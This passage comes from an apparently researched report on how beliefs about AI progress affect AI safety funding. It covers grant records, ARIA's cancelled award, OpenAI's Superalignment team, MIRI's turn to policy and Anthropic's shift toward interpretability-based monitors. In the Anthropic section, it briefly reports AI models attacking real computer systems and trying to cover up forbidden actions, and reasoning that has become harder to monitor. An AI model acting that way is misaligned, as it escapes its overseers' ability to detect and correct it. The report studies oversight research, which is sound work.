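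These engineers were discussing the same kind of fault as the invented quotations, but they blamed scoring rules, prompts and how hard it is to check an answer. Several said they would pay more for a model that reliably admitted ignorance, which gives some reason to expect commercial pressure to help. Another thought companies preferred fast answers to well-checked ones. How they describe a fault also affects who seems responsible for fixing it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, for example, Haldar calls the break-in more a systems problem than an alignment problem. A funder who agreed might leave the repair to security engineers, while one who saw the agents' behaviour as an alignment failure would have more reason to fund oversight research.

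### Reading forum debates as evidence

Forum debates are good evidence of people's reasons because critics press participants to explain themselves and the exchange stays on record. They also show people changing their minds in both directions. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in about a year. The overall estimate doesn't show that he had also become more optimistic that people would notice a misaligned AI and stop it.

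The same incident can alarm some people and reassure others. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, felt the break-in "viscerally" and said the company had paused training, while the economist Tyler Cowen seems to have been reassured by how little harm it did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought such an incident entirely predictable, so he was surprised that anyone familiar with the arguments had changed their mind.

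Forum threads do not show how common a view is, because people choose whether to post, confident or provocative essays attract replies, and a few regular participants can write much of a thread. Nobody appears to have published a study that sampled these discussions and systematically coded whether each poster expected safety by default. Counting the optimists in the comments on Garriga-Alonso's essay would not show how common optimism is, because he had invited readers to attack the essay.

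There is even less evidence that these arguments affect budgets. Besides the Garriga-Alonso case, one commenter said that the researcher Ethan Perez was concentrating on problems other than AI takeover because takeover worried him less. Both cases concern how researchers spend their time, and nobody in these discussions described a funder refusing a grant because it expected safety to come by default.

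People's public arguments can also leave out some of what they want. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the signatories included the inventor of Claude Code. Its inventor, Boris Cherny, had advised founders five months earlier to build for the next model.

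## Grant records and where safety money has gone

If the expectation that AI progress will fix reliability affects funding, verification and oversight research should get a smaller share of safety money as that expectation spreads. Grant records are the obvious place to look for such a change because a grant, unlike a survey answer or a forum post, costs the funder money. But there is no official account of AI safety spending. Volunteers and funders compile the existing accounts from grant databases, press releases and tax filings, and they differ on what to count.

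### Why totals for the same funder differ

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Four counts of its money give very different results:

| What the compiler counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants, in a dataset posted on LessWrong in July 2026 | To June 2026 | $177 million |
| Annual totals, in the same dataset | 2015–2024 | $305 million |
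| AI safety grants, in a funding overview updated in January 2025 | 2017–2024 | $336 million |
| Public grants from two of its funds, in a 2026 digest of funders on the EA Forum | 2025 only | About $400 million |

The figure for 2025 alone is more than twice the itemised total for the whole period. Spending grew quickly, but the itemised total should include 2025, so it must be missing many grants. The digest adds up 226 public grants. The LessWrong dataset notes that no published AI total was found for that year, and it records only some of the individual awards.

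Yearly totals can also mislead. Compilers usually count a whole grant in the year it was awarded, even if the recipient spends it over five years, as with the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. A single large award can look like a trend. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI for general support.

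Money that passes through two funders can be counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gets about half its money from Open Philanthropy, so the funding overview excludes those transfers. Pledges are an even less reliable measure of spending. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022, but the LessWrong dataset lists only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants that the fund made before the exchange collapsed that November.

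Whoever compiles the grant records also has to decide what counts as AI safety. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff separate philanthropy aimed at extreme risks from the larger field of AI ethics, which has concentrated on problems such as bias and transparency, but they acknowledge that the two communities share many concerns, including independent auditing. The funding overview covers only research on risks from advanced AI, so it would probably exclude a proof that a medical image classifier tolerates small changes to its input, even though that is a standard example of verification.

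The choice of what to count matters most for universities. The overview estimates academic funding for AI safety at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics in the effective altruism movement, which favours evidence-based giving, while the high figure also includes related work by other academics.

### What the $763.6 million consists of

The LessWrong dataset is useful because it cites a source for every entry and sorts most of the money by research topic. Its 79 entries total $763.6 million. Philanthropies account for about $415 million and governments for about $339 million, almost all of it since 2023. Field-building, which covers training programmes, fellowships and new institutions, received $326.1 million. Evaluations received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received $1.04 million.

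Many of these entries are annual totals or programme budgets rather than individual grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, made 89 grants in 2025 alone, more than the dataset has entries, so its $144 million must consist largely of annual totals. The author also acknowledges that several government entries are announced programme budgets, not necessarily money spent. Those for Britain, Canada and Australia come to about $255 million, so budgets and annual totals together make up roughly 52 percent of the $763.6 million. The average entry is $9.7 million, compared with $1.67 million for the average Open Philanthropy safety grant.

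About two thirds of the money for evaluations consists of the budgets of the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office. The author counted the first £100 million (about $125 million) for the UK's equivalent as field-building, even though testing models is a large part of the UK institute's work. Evaluations' share of the total would rise from 13 to 29 percent if all four bodies were counted as evaluators, and fall to 4 percent if all were counted as field-building.

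Individual grants are also missing from the LessWrong dataset. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in October 2024, found that Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, with 68 percent of the money, or about $19 million, going to evaluations and benchmarks. The dataset lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy under evaluations for all years. It also shows no itemised money for evaluations before 2024, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $325,000 to one evaluations team in 2023.

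The dataset's funding total for interpretability is certainly too low. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research, which is two and a half times that total. The author calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its funding and the field's average ratio of papers to dollars. Adding the EleutherAI grant reduces that to about 10 times.

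The author's keyword search of the preprint server arXiv found 69 interpretability papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025. The number of safety papers as a whole grew slightly faster, from 351 to 3,813, so interpretability's share of the field did not increase by this measure. The two counts come from separate searches, and a keyword search misses older papers that predate a term's popularity.

General grants cause a different error, because a compiler has to guess how the recipient used the money. The dataset's author associates Redwood Research with AI control, which is research on getting useful work from AI systems while stopping any that try to cause harm. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $20.1 million in 2021 and 2022, but by the author's account, Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023. The earlier grants are therefore not evidence that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund AI control.

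Field-building money also pays for research. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy credits graduates of the training programmes it funds with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and research on loss of control. One of these programmes, MATS, was training more than 100 researchers a year. A grant to MATS might therefore fund a good deal of oversight research without the word "oversight" appearing in any database.

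Fellowship projects reveal more about the research itself than the label "field-building" does. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentors' research plans from MATS and three similar programmes in December 2026, then tagged them by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn. However, a project count treats a three-month project with one student the same as a much larger one, and mentors may propose topics that suit beginners. Converting the count into budget shares would require knowing what each project cost.

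The LessWrong dataset names recipients only in its descriptions, so it links funders to topics but not to organisations. Manifund's *Trace*, a database compiled from public sources, lists recipients separately and so could help trace general grants.

### Shares for verification and oversight

There is no agreed total for verification or oversight funding, but the LessWrong dataset can give a rough range, depending on which entries count. The largest clear case of verification funding is Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that David Dalrymple directs. The narrowest count of oversight funding here includes only the grants to Redwood from 2021 to 2023.

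| What counts | Amount | Share of $763.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: Safeguarded AI only | $74 million | 10% |
| Verification: also two US programmes on safe and robust machine learning | $104 million | 14% |
| Oversight: Redwood only | $32 million | 4% |
| Oversight: also everything under evaluations | $129 million | 17% |
| Oversight: also the first £100 million for the UK institute | $254 million | 33% |

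Most researchers consider evaluating AI systems part of oversight, so 17 percent is a better starting estimate of oversight's share than 4 percent. But because some grants are missing from the records, the true share could easily be double or half that. For example, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Counting that one grant would raise the narrowest estimate from about 4 percent to nearly 9 percent.

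The verification share is even less stable. If announced budgets don't count as grants, Safeguarded AI drops out and the narrow share is zero. A US National Science Foundation programme could also be counted as verification or left out. It sought stronger assurance than a fixed set of tests can give, which sounds like verification, but it also asked for better monitoring and ways to inspect a model's internal workings.

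These figures probably understate funding for verification more than funding for oversight. Researchers were proving properties of software long before AI safety was a field, and research councils may record such work under computer science or engineering, where a search for "AI safety" would miss it.

### Money outside the grant records

Companies pay for much of the research that grant records miss. The funding overview estimates that safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller London company, cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies guesses about staff numbers by typical salaries, then doubles the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The estimate assumes 25 to 95 safety staff in total and is badly out of date, since it gives Anthropic 164 employees. Even then, the estimated spending was comparable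 to the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

A company can also cut its support for safety research without any change in grant records. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to supervise AI systems smarter than people, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. This may have been the largest single loss of support for oversight research, but it does not appear in the LessWrong dataset's totals because the promise had no dollar value attached.

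Company publications give some idea of what the money buys. Much of the best-known interpretability work of 2024 and 2025 came from companies, including Anthropic's tracing of how its models reach their answers and DeepMind's free tools for studying the Gemma models. This helps explain how the number of interpretability papers could grow with so little grant money. Companies have also published oversight research, such as OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on training models not to act covertly. But publications are a poor guide to spending because companies choose what to release, and a team that spends a year monitoring its employer's AI agents may publish nothing.

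Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want, is the clearest example of companies taking over a safety topic. The LessWrong author found no itemised grants for it or for the reward models it relies on, yet papers on these and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, and companies adopted it because it improved their products. A funder who left this topic to industry, expecting companies to pay for it, would have been right, but companies may not do the same for verification. The large number of papers also doesn't mean the technique has solved the problems it was meant to address.

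Some outside support comes as credits instead of cash. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service to researchers studying the safety of models that anyone can download. Someone compiling grant records could count the credits at list price, count them at their cost to the company, or leave them out.

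Investors are another source. The LessWrong author counts $268.5 million of investment in five safety startups and keeps it separate from grants because investors expect a return:

| Company | Investment | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | AI security |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | AI security |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | AI security and evaluation |
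| Lakera | $20 million | AI security |

None of the five mainly sells formal verification, but investors have also backed companies that train AI to write computer-checked proofs. These companies' tools can check software, but investors may value them mostly as a route to better mathematical reasoning. A total for verification investment that included them would reflect enthusiasm for AI progress at least as much as demand for checks on it.

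Safety research is a small part of AI research, at most a few percent of papers. The author's search found about 7,700 safety papers from 2021 to 2025, while papers in the main machine learning categories since 2015 number in the hundreds of thousands. This small share is weak evidence of whether people think safety problems can be solved, because they may avoid the field for other reasons, including pay and a lack of jobs.

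### Whether verification or oversight lost share

In the LessWrong dataset, whether oversight's share of funding rose or fell over time depends on how the compiler classifies one UK government body. The dataset has about $242 million for 2022 and 2023 and $335 million from 2024 to June 2026. If oversight means evaluations plus the listed grants to Redwood, its share rose from about 9 percent in the earlier period to 29 percent in the later one. If it also includes the £100 million the UK announced in 2023, the share fell from about 61 percent to 29 percent. Adding the UK's later Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, would raise the later figure only to about 39 percent.

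Under the narrow definition, verification's share of the money rose from almost nothing to about a fifth in the later period, entirely because of ARIA's programme. One agency's decision is not a trend, but it is evidence against any claim that funders in general had given up on verification.

Following one funder avoids some of these problems. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had fallen since peaking in 2022. Excluding evaluations, they had fallen by about 80 percent, which implies a drop from around $45 million to $9 million. A funder who came to expect companies to fix most faults might produce this pattern by paying for tests of the fixes instead of the fixes themselves.

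However, the size of the fall is doubtful. The post appeared before the end of 2024, and its author classified most grants from their names alone. Open Philanthropy has put its own spending for that year at about $50 million, not $28 million. The annual series in the LessWrong dataset peaks in 2021, not 2022. Evaluations are also a form of oversight, so even if the figures are right, they show one kind of oversight research gaining at the expense of other technical work.

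Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, explained the low spending differently. He said the organisation had too few grantmakers, had struggled to hire people with the technical background, and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. He was explaining his own organisation's record, but later events fit his account reasonably well. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for $40 million of technical research in 21 areas, including adversarial testing and theoretical approaches to alignment. It would have had little reason to do so if it expected AI progress to solve these problems.

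Staff shortages and grantmakers' beliefs can also act together. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They judge applications and also look for people to start new organisations. A grantmaker who expects reliability to come by default may never look for someone to found a verification group.

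Testing whether funding followed confidence in scaling would also require a yearly measure of that confidence, which none of the surveys provides. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers and the AAAI survey asked different people different questions. Even with such a measure, there would be only about ten years of grants to compare it with, and a few very large awards would dominate the totals in several of those years.

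Confidence in AI can also increase safety funding by making donors richer. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but the field's funders already expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, up from roughly $550 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum digest. Some of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice.

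Funding for a research area can grow even as its share of the safety budget falls. If enthusiasm for AI tripled the safety budget and halved verification's share, verification researchers would still have 50 percent more money, and they might see no sign that anyone had lost interest in their work.

Lower expectations of AI progress can also reduce the money available for safety research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If AI progress disappointed investors, verification would look more necessary because better models would be less likely to fix reliability, but its main donors would have less to give.

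## Funding decisions that cited such a belief

Grant records seldom give a funder's reasons, but funders sometimes explain them in interviews, strategy documents and announcements. In a few cases, those reasons include a belief about how AI will progress or whether anyone will solve a problem in time. The best-documented case is from 2025, when ARIA, the British research funder, cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research. The programme director expected ordinary AI progress to supply much of what the award would have funded, so the agency put the money into verification tools.

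### ARIA's cancelled award

The award was part of Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that David Dalrymple was directing. Nora Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original plan had a technical aim and a political one. The technical aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. If this succeeded, the political aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a stated safety requirement before anyone acts on it.

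Part of the budget paid for the mathematical languages and software needed to describe a system and prove things about it. The £18 million, about 30 percent of the total, would have gone to training AI systems to use those tools. The rest of the plan was to apply the tools and the trained AI systems to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered the whole £18 million to a single organisation. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other funders. A company or university could take part only through a separate non-profit. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages to explain how the organisation would work and up to ten for the technical questions.

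One of those technical questions was similar to the one missing from the surveys of researchers. Applicants had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, then predict how those measurements would change over two years as AI improved generally. An honest answer would have disclosed any expectation that a general-purpose model would catch up by 2027, giving ARIA a rough estimate of how much difference the award would make.

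In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple described a conversation with two colleagues shortly before applications closed. He told them that he would probably not select any team. A dedicated machine learning team seemed to him much less valuable than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple hadn't realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Applications were due by 1 October, so the decision was probably made around September.

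Dalrymple based his expectation on a trend. He said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the research group METR had also exceeded expectations. He gave no probability, and "soon" is vague, but the expectation was reasonable. A general model with one simple prompt far outperformed AutoVerus, a specialised proof-writing system. An organisation that spent 2026 and 2027 training its own models could easily have seen general models outperform them too.

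The cancelled award and the verification tools differ in how AI progress affects their value. A specially trained model competes with the next general model, so it loses value as general models improve. A tool that checks proofs becomes more useful when AI can write more of them. Ammann gives the example of a Lyapunov function, a standard way to prove that a system is stable. Suppose a controller moves a power grid from state *x* to state *f*(*x*) at each step, and engineers want the grid to settle at a target state *x*\*. They look for a function *V* such that

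$$V(x^{*})=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; V(f(x))<V(x) \;\text{ for every } x\neq x^{*}.$$

*V* measures how far the grid is from its target, and it falls at every step. Under standard conditions on *f* and *V*, this proves that the grid will settle at *x*\*. Finding *V* can be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so a neural network can search for *V* while a small, trusted program checks the result. The engineers don't have to trust the network, because the program will reject a bad answer.

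According to Ammann, the £18 million went to tools of this kind. Verification funding rose by that amount if only tools are counted, but the programme's total stayed at £59 million, and the cancelled award would also have served verification. Either way, confidence in AI progress moved a large sum towards the part of the field that doesn't rely on trusting AI, and took no money out of the field as a whole.

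Dalrymple's belief was also narrower than the belief that reliability will come by default. He expected AI to become good at writing models and proofs, which is a claim about capability. Ammann lists reliability among the open questions. How much AI can help the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she doesn't assume they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". People still have to check that the stated requirement is the right one.

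Ammann's second reason for the programme's new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She uses this to explain the focus on making society more resilient, and attributes the reallocation of the £18 million to AI progress alone. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because the cancelled award would have helped to build the gatekeeper system and so would have lost some of its purpose even if AI had progressed no faster than expected. Dalrymple did not mention international agreement in the November interview. He did say that society might change sooner than he had thought, which favoured work on software because it produces results quickly.

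The strict conditions may also have mattered, though Dalrymple didn't give them as a reason. He hadn't seen the final applications when he predicted that he would select nobody, but ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals, so he may have had some idea of how they were coping with the requirements.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. HACMS, an American military research programme, had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard an occupied helicopter. The difficulty was that the effort of proving software correct grew quickly with its size. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as water supply and air traffic control. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants, ARIA offers funding for security software with machine-checked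 proofs, which teams build in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it.

### Paying for research in case the default fails

OpenAI has justified a grant by the possibility that its own expectations are wrong. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up in July 2025. The company puts much of its own effort into methods meant to keep pace with more capable models, so it wanted some research to be useful even if today's leading methods fail to "scale in the way we expect".

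This kind of insurance works only if the outside research doesn't fail for the same reasons as the company's. Suppose OpenAI's methods have a 20 percent chance of failing, and an outside project has a 10 percent chance of success. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 18 percent, so the project removes a tenth of the risk. If the project relies on the same assumptions and can succeed only when OpenAI's methods do, it removes none. OpenAI therefore asked for "uncorrelated work", and the projects range widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one in which economists study the rules and incentives around AI systems. In another, physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

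OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, and ARIA is another backer. The fund's organisers have less confidence in existing methods than OpenAI does. UK AISI considers these methods "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Two backers can therefore support the same research with quite different values of *d*, as long as neither puts it very close to 1.

OpenAI also had practical reasons. The institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, so the company could fund more of them without setting up its own selection process. OpenAI argued that company researchers have no particular advantage in many kinds of theoretical work. Goodwill may have played a part, since the institute belongs to a government that tests OpenAI's models, although OpenAI didn't mention this in its announcement.

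In 2026, Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant, which reflected both doubt about default solutions and confidence in AI. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded that June to do theoretical and experimental alignment research. Its chief scientist and founder, Geoffrey Irving, came from UK AISI, as did other members of the team that had run the Alignment Project. At its launch, Resolution argued that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years and that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready. It also argued that AI companies mostly react to problems after finding them, which gives little reason for confidence before they train a much more capable system.

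Resolution wants stronger evidence in advance. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, its term for a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train real models so that the assumptions hold more closely.

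AI's recent progress in mathematics made this seem feasible. Resolution cites the improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and an AI's disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also argues that theory suits automation because an organisation using AI for research will produce a great many bad ideas, and attempting a proof helps to separate them from the good ones. In the budget model, doubts about companies' methods lower *d* and AI's help raises *s*, the chance that extra research will succeed. Both changes favour spending more. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, since research also takes judgement and AI's errors of judgement can be very hard to catch.

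These are the recipient's reasons, though, and Coefficient Giving may have had others. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), but that describes its size, not the reasons for it. Resolution reports that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, so the funder was apparently unsure how fast the organisation could grow. The two sides reached an agreement within six weeks of their first conversation. Peter Favaloro had described the funder, under its old name, as short of grantmakers rather than money, and a funder in that position has an obvious reason to like one very large grant to experienced researchers.

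### The Superalignment pledge and its end

OpenAI made an even more ambitious commitment in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company wrote that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and that its existing methods would not scale to one, but it believed a concentrated effort could solve the core technical problems in four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with a great deal of computing power. On this view, the problem is too hard to be solved without dedicated work but not hopeless, which puts it in the middle of the range, where optimal spending in the budget model is highest.

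OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured when it made the pledge, to be used over four years. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote as he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. *Fortune* reported that the company had never given the team the share of computing power it had promised.

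OpenAI did not say that the closure happened because it had come to expect safety by default. Competition for computing power and the loss of both leaders could explain it equally well. A company can also keep believing that a problem is hard while finding other uses for its computers more pressing. The episode is good evidence that a belief helped to produce the pledge, but it reveals almost nothing about why the pledge was undone.

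### How pessimism moved MIRI towards policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has twice changed course because it changed its mind about whether alignment would be solved. Malo Bourgon recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so AI would be safe by default. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then examined this assumption and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003, MIRI had turned to alignment.

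The second change began in 2020, when MIRI's leaders concluded that their three-year effort on a new engineering-heavy approach to alignment had largely failed. They started to scale back research late that year. In 2023 they made policy and public communication their main priorities, and Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced the strategy in January 2024. The aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better.

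MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the decision to two beliefs. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments. It became more hopeful because the public and policymakers reacted to ChatGPT by taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI began to cut research more than two years before it saw this policy opportunity, so pessimism alone seems to have been enough to cause the cuts, while the new hope influenced what replaced the research.

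ARIA's programme and MIRI moved in opposite directions partly because of different views on the prospects for international agreement. In 2023, MIRI saw a better chance of agreement and put its effort there. By 2026, Ammann thought agreement was less likely and favoured technical defences that work without it.

MIRI's spending totals give only a rough idea of the sums involved because they don't separate research from other work. According to MIRI (2024), its annual spending between 2019 and 2023 peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, a drop of 30 percent. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 as the policy and communications teams grew. The totals alone don't show the change in what the money bought. MIRI also said it didn't know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for policy work, so donors may not have acted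 on the belief that influenced its staff.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the decision. One staff member argued that the organisation had a greater advantage in research, and that solid technical evidence for regulators was scarcer than public arguments. A commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. Nobody seems to have measured that effect, but a well-known alignment organisation's loss of hope could plausibly make a young researcher or a donor hesitate, even one who had never examined the reasons for it.

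### New priorities at Anthropic

A belief can redirect safety research inside a company even when no grant is involved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work by breaking them into pieces that people can interpret. Over the past year it has turned to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

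One of the reasons is a belief that oversight will get harder as models improve. Developers now catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to work less well because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

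The team also changed direction to work on a more urgent problem. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Producing a complete account of a model's workings had also proved difficult and had a low chance of success, while tools that translate internal activity into text were progressing well and had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses. Lindsey gives no budget or staff numbers for either kind of work.

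Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and began to look for problems it could help solve directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. The two teams read each other's research closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. But it still makes it less likely that internal politics alone explain the change at Anthropic.

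### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Belief stated | Sum | Movement of resources | Other reasons, stated or likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA cancels a machine learning award | AI progress will supply many of the capabilities | £18 million | From training specialised AI to verification tools | International agreement less likely; strict conditions |
| OpenAI backs the Alignment Project | Today's dominant methods may not scale as expected | $7.5 million | To independent alignment research | Proposals already reviewed; goodwill |
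| Coefficient Giving backs Resolution | Alignment may not be ready in time, and AI can speed up theory (the recipient's view) | Up to $160 million | To alignment theory and automated research | Experienced founders; few grantmakers |
| OpenAI creates Superalignment | Existing methods will not scale, but four years' work could solve the problem | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | To oversight research | None stated |
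| OpenAI closes Superalignment | None | Unknown | Away from a dedicated oversight team | Resignations; demand for computing power |
| MIRI changes strategy | Nobody is likely to solve alignment in time | Unknown share of $5 million to $8 million a year | From alignment research to policy | More public concern about AI |
| Anthropic's interpretability team changes priorities | Reading models' outputs will catch fewer problems | Not published | From long-term understanding to near-term oversight | Incidents to investigate; slow progress on the old goal |

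No funder in these cases cut verification or oversight research because it expected AI to become reliable by default. ARIA came closest, since it dropped something it expected to get without funding it, but it kept the money in verification. MIRI made the clearest move out of technical research, and did so because it was pessimistic. OpenAI, Resolution and Anthropic put money or effort into the field because they doubted that default methods would be enough.

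The sums don't measure how strongly people held these beliefs. Coefficient Giving's grant is roughly twenty times the size of OpenAI's, but making grants is Coefficient Giving's purpose. The decisions also differ in how directly a belief could affect them. Dalrymple both held the belief and ran the programme, which makes the link between belief and budget unusually direct. At Resolution, one organisation stated the belief and another controlled the money.

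### Why the stated reasons may be incomplete

People who announce a funding decision usually want something from their readers. Resolution was recruiting staff and hoped to raise more money, and MIRI asked prospective donors to get in touch, so both had reason to stress the arguments most likely to appeal to those readers. A programme director who says that AI has progressed faster than expected also sounds better informed than one who says that the applications were weak. The stated reasons may still be true, but the organisations chose which reasons to publish.

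The reasons funders publish can also change over time. Ammann's remark about international agreement appeared about six months after Dalrymple's interview. ARIA may have had this reason from the start and not mentioned it, or the prospects for agreement may have worsened in the meantime. A note written on the day of the decision would settle which, but funders rarely publish such notes.

Even a complete list of reasons would not show which was decisive. Whether the belief affected the funding decision depends on what ARIA would have done if AI had progressed only as fast as Dalrymple expected. He might have given the award to the best applicant, or still found nobody who met the conditions. His account makes the first quite plausible, because he gives the loss of value as the reason he expected to select no one. Few other funders have described their thinking in that much detail.

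Rejections are even harder to study. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101, funded 60 and published the names of the winners. It judged the rest on criteria such as relevance and feasibility, and a reviewer who thought that companies would solve a problem anyway could have marked a proposal down on either. Readers can't tell from the public list whether this happened, or how often.

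A private foundation can give even less explanation. It may tell an applicant that the project is not a good fit, or never reply to the first email. Telling researchers that better models will soon make their work unnecessary invites an argument, and the foundation has little to gain from one.

ARIA's own decision nearly went unnoticed in this way. Dalrymple had planned to let the competition finish, although he thought it would probably end without a winner. If his colleague had not suggested stopping it, the only public record might have been a call for proposals that led to no award, and outsiders could reasonably have concluded that nobody good enough had applied.

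Funders announce grants but not refusals, so the public record also overrepresents doubt that AI progress will fix reliability by default. Such doubt tends to lead to grants, while confidence tends to lead to refusals. Suppose funders made 50 grants out of doubt and 50 refusals out of confidence, then published their reasons for 45 of the grants and one of the refusals. Doubt would appear in the record 45 times as often as confidence, although the two were equally common. The real proportions are unknown, so the absence of a documented cut to verification or oversight is only weak evidence that such cuts are rare.

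Funders could fix much of this with little effort. When they turn down a proposal, they could record whether they expected somebody else to solve the problem, and by what date, then publish yearly totals without naming applicants. ARIA's cancelled call included a question about how far general AI progress would get without the award, which would work just as well for other funders. They could ask every applicant this question, answer it themselves before deciding, and compare both answers with what AI systems could do two years later.

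## Studies of whether expectations change what gets researched

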